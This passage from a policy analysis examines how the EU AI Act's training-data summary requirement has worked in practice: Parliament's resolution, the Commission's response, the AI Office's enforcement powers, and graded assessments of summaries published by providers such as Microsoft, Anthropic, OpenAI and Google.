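On 10 March 2026, the European Parliament responded to these complaints in a non-binding resolution, *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence*, which it adopted by 460 votes to 71, with 88 abstentions. The preamble contains a demand that rightsholders had made before the template existed, for an itemised list of every protected work that a provider used in training. The numbered requests to the Commission are milder and omit this demand. In them, Parliament recommended that the Commission keep working with AI providers and others to improve the template, and said that templates should be living documents with regular updates.

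An itemised list would give all four holders an answer, but providers may be unable to compile one. As the preamble notes, copyright arises automatically, without registration, so there is no complete register against which a provider could check billions of web pages. Exempla could list every page it had used, but it would often not know who owned the text or pictures on it.

Parliament also proposed that providers give documentation of the protected works they had used to a trusted intermediary, such as the EU Intellectual Property Office (EUIPO). The intermediary could then notify the rightsholders. If the documentation stayed confidential, this would largely meet the trade-secret objection, because competitors would not see it. In the preamble, Parliament denied that information about which third-party content a provider used is a trade secret, although in its requests it asked the Commission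 to take trade secrets into account.

Parliament's most far-reaching request is for a rebuttable presumption that a provider used protected works if it has not fully complied with the transparency obligations set out in the resolution. If the photographer sued under such a rule, the court would assume that Exempla had used the pictures unless Exempla proved otherwise. If the photographer won, Exempla would pay the reasonable legal costs. Because the resolution's transparency obligations go beyond current law, the presumption might apply even to a provider that had completed today's template perfectly.

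In its reply, the European Commission defended the template and again referred rightsholders to voluntary requests and Article 8. It did not take up the itemised list or the presumption, but it promised to explore "complementary mechanisms" to help rightsholders get the information they need for licensing and enforcement, and to look into ways of strengthening their position in disputes. It was also finishing a study on a registry of opt-outs that would recognise works by digital fingerprints of their content. Such a registry could help the novelist more than a longer summary, since an opt-out would apply to the book wherever someone had posted it.

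### Whether lists of sources produce accountability

Some critics doubt that any list would be enough. Orr argues that knowing what is in a dataset reveals little about why a developer included it or how anyone could contest the decision, so developers should also disclose how they made their choices, such as how their crawlers decide which pages to collect. This is a good argument about bias, because a crawler that favours well-linked English-language sites will shape what a model learns. It is weaker for copyright, because a court deciding whether Exempla infringed a novelist's rights needs to know whether Exempla copied the book and whether an exception applied, and Exempla's reasons for wanting the book are mostly irrelevant to that.

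Shen and colleagues raise an objection that is harder to answer, which is that there is a "specification gap" between what legislators want transparency to achieve and what they require companies to disclose. To protect copyright, they argue, a rightsholder needs to be able to submit a work and learn whether it is in the training data. General descriptions of datasets cannot replace this "membership query". The photographer's case supports their argument, as does the novelist's when the dataset is as large as Common Crawl.

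They also doubt that regulators will enforce disclosure rules, and cite American food labels as a warning. In 1994, US regulators sampled products at random and found that 48% misstated their vitamin A and C content, yet they later stopped random sampling. AI training data is harder to check than food, because a model can learn from a text without ever reproducing it. If a novelist can't get a chatbot to recite a passage from their book, the book may still have been in the training data.

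The EU is better placed than California here because it has a compulsory form, a designated regulator and much larger fines. Outsiders can also check parts of a summary without seeing the training data. For example, a newspaper can compare its server logs with what a provider says about its crawler, and a novelist can open a dataset that the summary names.

A membership query also has weaknesses. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that verifying the answer requires access to the training data, so a rightsholder told "no" would have to trust the provider or persuade a court to check. The rightsholder would also have to ask every provider about every work, while anyone can search a published list of domains in a few seconds.

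## Who has published a summary, and how the rule is enforced

### Deadlines and penalties

The summary is due on release for models placed on the EU market since 2 August 2025, and by 2 August 2027 for older ones. The AI Office could not penalise anyone for ignoring the duty until its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. Its main powers are to request information and documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, require corrective measures and impose fines (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). It can also restrict a model's access to the EU market, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

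The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million. Just before the enforcement powers took effect, Fortune (2026) reported that the AI Office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies, and that the Commission could interview company staff during investigations.

When the template came out, Open Future warned that providers might present new releases as incremental updates of old models to qualify for the 2027 deadline and gain two more years. Whether a release counts as an update depends on whether it shares a pre-training run with the older model, which outsiders usually can't tell. In January 2026, Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data* reported that the Commission was still assessing which newer models had to comply immediately.

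### Model cards and unlabelled files

In the first months, several large developers published a short description of their training data instead of a summary. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) quotes three of them in full. OpenAI's, for GPT-5, is one sentence that mentions public information from the internet, information from third parties, and information from users, human trainers and researchers. Mistral's, for Mistral Large 3, is slightly longer and lists what people typed into Mistral's products as training data. Google's is in Gemini 3 Pro's model card, a document describing the model. Google's description covers nearly the same categories as the template, from public datasets to synthetic data, but doesn't name any datasets or crawlers.

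None of these counts as a summary under the Act, because Article 53(1)(d) requires providers to use the template. Even the shortest answers the template allows would disclose more, such as size bands and the months in which the provider crawled the web. All three companies had also committed to this duty by signing the Code of Practice.

Microsoft's Phi-4 is harder to classify. Its Hugging Face page includes a file called a "data summary card", which has a structure similar to the template's, but nothing in the file identifies it as the summary that the Act requires. Blankvoort and colleagues assessed it anyway, because people looking for the summary would reasonably take the file for one. The file leaves out whole sections of the template, so it would fall short even if it were labelled as the required summary. Microsoft has until August 2027 to fix this, because Phi-4 came out in December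 2024.

### The first quality study

Blankvoort and colleagues first looked for summaries from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and xAI, and found none, even using the AI search features of Google and ChatGPT. They then searched an index of open-source models. By 20 January 2026 they had found four summaries, plus the Phi-4 file.

The scheme for grading these documents splits the template into 242 metrics, each of which tests one piece of information. For example, the field for the provider's name and contact details is split into two metrics. Each metric belongs to one of six dimensions. Four of them (clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness) make up the transparency score. The other two, accessibility and comprehension, make up the usefulness score, which is meant to show whether a reader could act on the information.

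For each metric, an evaluator gave 1 point for a sufficient answer, 0.5 for a partly sufficient one and 0 for an insufficient one, then weighted the score by the metric's importance. The calculation left out metrics that did not apply to a model. Optional fields counted as if they were compulsory, to reward providers that volunteered more information. A second person checked the scores, and the two recorded no disagreements.

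| Model | Provider | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 92.9% (A) | 97.1% (A+) |
| Bielik v3 11B Instruct | SpeakLeash | 88.0% (B+) | 71.1% (C+) |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87.0% (B+) | 94.7% (A) |
| SmolLM3-3B | Hugging Face | 82.5% (B+) | 86.0% (B+) |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33.3% (D) | 24.5% (F) |

The Swiss AI Initiative filled in every field for Apertus and marked those that did not apply. Hugging Face lost points for leaving out one of the fields on synthetic data and putting the answer in the next one, and for using an interactive web page that was hard to save. SpeakLeash, a Polish open-source project, referred readers to research papers for details of its public datasets instead of including those details in the summary. Microsoft's answers were the weakest. When asked whether it had used public data, it wrote that it follows all relevant laws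 on personal information.

These scores measure the quality of the documents. Blankvoort and colleagues did not compare the answers with the training data, so a summary that was clear and complete but false could have earned an A. The scores also depend on how much a provider had to explain. Bria AI trained only on licensed data, which the template requires providers to say very little about, and it scored 100% for transparency on crawled data. Apertus and SmolLM3, whose developers relied on datasets that other people had compiled, also scored 100% on that measure. The evaluators chose the weights themselves and acknowledged that they had not tested the method with rightsholders, providers or the AI Office. One evaluator, Gahntz, had co-written the civil society blueprint for the template.

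In March 2026, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz argued in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* that if small teams could publish a good summary, well-funded companies certainly could. This is convincing as far as effort is concerned, but a company that crawls the web, holds data on many millions of users and is defending copyright lawsuits has more to disclose than Bria AI and would risk more by disclosing it.

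### From five documents to eighty

By mid-2026, some large developers had begun to publish summaries. Maynard, in *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal*, counted summaries for eleven models from seven providers, including Google, Meta and OpenAI. He found none using the template from Anthropic, Mistral or xAI, and suggested that the companies that had not published were mostly relying on the 2027 deadline.

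That explanation is doubtful. Mistral Large 3 came out in December 2025 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, so the 2027 deadline would apply only if these models shared a pre-training run with a much older model. All three companies had also published summaries by 7 August, five days after enforcement began, which suggests that the start of enforcement mattered more to them than the 2027 deadline.

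On that date, the AI Accountability Lab, the group at Trinity College Dublin where Blankvoort and Pandit work, published a new count in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). The lab had found 39 summaries and evaluated 38 of them, and it thought that about 20 models lacked one. The evaluated summaries averaged around C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness, well below the grades of the four labelled summaries from January.

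By early December 2026, the AI Accountability Lab's online tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, listed 80 summaries, 64 of which the lab had graded. It also listed 46 models for which the lab considered a summary mandatory but could not find one. The table shows the records of some of the best-known providers.

| Provider | Summaries found | Models without one | Transparency grades | Usefulness grades |
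|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20 | 1 | D to C+ | F to C |
| Anthropic | 9 | 6 | C to C+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | 7 | 4 | C+ | D+ |
| Mistral | 5 | 2 | C | C |
| ByteDance | 4 | 0 | C | D to D+ |
| Meta | 3 | 0 | C | D+ |
| Google | 2 | 14 | C+ | C |
| xAI | 2 | 0 | C to C+ | C |
| Amazon | 1 | 1 | C+ | C+ |
| DeepSeek | 1 | 0 | D+ | D+ |
| IBM | 0 | 4 | none | none |

Small developers and public projects, such as the French company Pleias, the Swiss AI Initiative and OpenLLM France, still get the top grades. Microsoft's twenty summaries include several that are not due until 2027, such as those for the 2023 models Phi-1 and Phi-2. Twelve of the twenty had no grade yet.

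The counts of missing summaries are less certain than the counts of published ones. The AI Accountability Lab calls its analysis preliminary, and summaries for some of the 46 models may not be due yet. If Claude Opus 4.1 came from the same pre-training run as Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025, Anthropic has until August 2027 to publish its summary. Google's total of 14 depends partly on how many of its Gemini models count as separate. The overall count may also be too low, because the tracker has no entries for the Chinese companies Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Moonshot and Xiaomi, although the group had noted in August that they had published no summaries for their recent models. GPT-5, which began OpenAI's period of short descriptions, is on neither list.

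### What the large developers disclose

The summaries do contain some facts that the earlier descriptions lacked. Maynard reports that Google, Meta and OpenAI all trained on text, images, audio and video, with more than 10 trillion tokens of text. Meta and OpenAI disclosed that they had used user data. OpenAI's came from products such as ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex. The developers of Apertus, Bielik and SmolLM3 said they had not used user data.

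The summaries often omit the answers that would help rightsholders most. In August, the AI Accountability Lab found that no provider had named the websites it crawled, even though the form requires a list of the top domains. Most providers said they had used Common Crawl but didn't say which version, so nobody can look up which pages they might have taken. Mistral did not name its crawler, and website owners need that name to block it. The AI Office could spot all these gaps by reading the completed forms, without seeing any training data.

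Other answers were given but are hard to rely on. Anthropic wrote that "some data" was collected up to a certain date. Microsoft wrote that it "may" filter illegal content in a particular way, which leaves open whether it did so for the model in question. The illegal content field in xAI's summary for Grok did not mention measures against child sexual abuse material. Google covered a family of models with one document, despite significant differences in how it had trained them. Anthropic and Mistral did better by publishing separate summaries for models in the same family, which often revealed technical and legal differences.

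The summaries were also hard to find. The AI Accountability Lab found those of Google, Anthropic and Mistral almost by accident, on dedicated pages. It found OpenAI's on a general help page about the AI Act rather than with the company's model documentation.

### How the developers explain themselves

Blankvoort and colleagues report that in January 2026 Google and OpenAI told journalists they were working on understanding the requirements, while Mistral did not respond. Google and OpenAI's excuse was weak, since both have large legal departments and the template had been out for six months. But it had some merit, because the Commission itself was still working out which newer models had to comply immediately.

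OpenAI may have a better defence for one of its missing summaries. It published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol. The AI Accountability Lab concedes that Sol may not need its own summary if it is only a variant of Luna. The group still planned to count such models separately in future, because both are advanced enough to pose systemic risk. That reasoning is questionable, because the duty to publish a summary is the same for models with and without systemic risk. Whether Sol needs its own summary depends instead on whether the two models share a pre-training run and whether their summaries would differ.

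Open Future thought that companies were buying time, each waiting for another to publish the first full summary. It also suspected that they did not want to admit that they all train on essentially the same material, everything publicly available. If so, their lists of top domains would be almost identical and would reveal no trade secrets. No one can test this until at least two large developers publish their lists.

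Fear of litigation is a simpler explanation. It was already a concern under California's law, and the Law Society of Ireland's *AI models must now set out training-data provenance* notes the same risk for the EU's summaries. Reddit, for example, sued Anthropic in 2025, alleging that it scraped users' comments to train Claude, and Anthropic's summaries contain no list of domains that could confirm or refute this. According to the AI Accountability Lab, none of the summaries it had seen by August mentioned any data source that was the subject of a lawsuit over AI training.

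### The AI Office's first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI providers in the EU, describes the Office's approach before August as very cooperative. He writes that the requests show the Office now expects providers to have their documentation ready.

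Some of the requests were about security and safety. Separately, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the Commission asked more than 30 companies to explain how they comply with EU copyright rules. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, told the outlet that the Commission had contacted developers that had not published the training data form or had not answered informal questions about copyright. By that description, a company that had published a vague summary and answered the informal questions might not have received a request.

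The Commission did not name the companies, but Virkkunen wrote on LinkedIn that they are located across the world, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral did not immediately reply when Euractiv asked whether the Commission had contacted them.

The Star describes a request as a preliminary step before a possible formal investigation. A request does not mean that the Commission suspects a particular violation. Companies are legally required to answer. If one does not, the Commission can send a second request and then fine the company for not replying. It can also order specific measures or fine a company for breaking the underlying rules.

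No outcome of the copyright requests had become public by late November. Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents, such as how many there had been and how they had affected the EU. An open letter from civil society groups, members of the European Parliament and researchers urged EU leaders to follow up the requests with every available measure, including fines and removal from the market. The letter, too, was about the safety of the most advanced models, not copyright.

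The requests may still have had an effect. In early August, the AI Accountability Lab could find a summary from only one Chinese provider, MiniMax. By December, ByteDance, DeepSeek and Tencent had published theirs. The number of known summaries doubled over the same period, but this is weaker evidence because companies released new models and the lab kept searching.

### No review of the template so far

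The Explanatory Notice allowed the Commission to review the template before enforcement began, in light of technical developments and practical experience. There is no sign that it did, and providers still use the July 2025 form. In its 2026 reply to Parliament, the Commission wrote that it would monitor how providers use the template and review it "where necessary", but it did not announce a review.

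The first summaries show that the field for the amount of text data needs revising. SmolLM3, a small model with 3 billion parameters, is in the same top band as Gemini 3 Pro. Maynard expects pressure for finer bands or actual numbers as more models pass 10 trillion tokens. Blankvoort and colleagues recommended a guide to what each field should contain and suggested that the AI Office test the fields with the summaries' intended users. These changes would not require amending the Act, but a better form would not help with providers that leave required fields blank.
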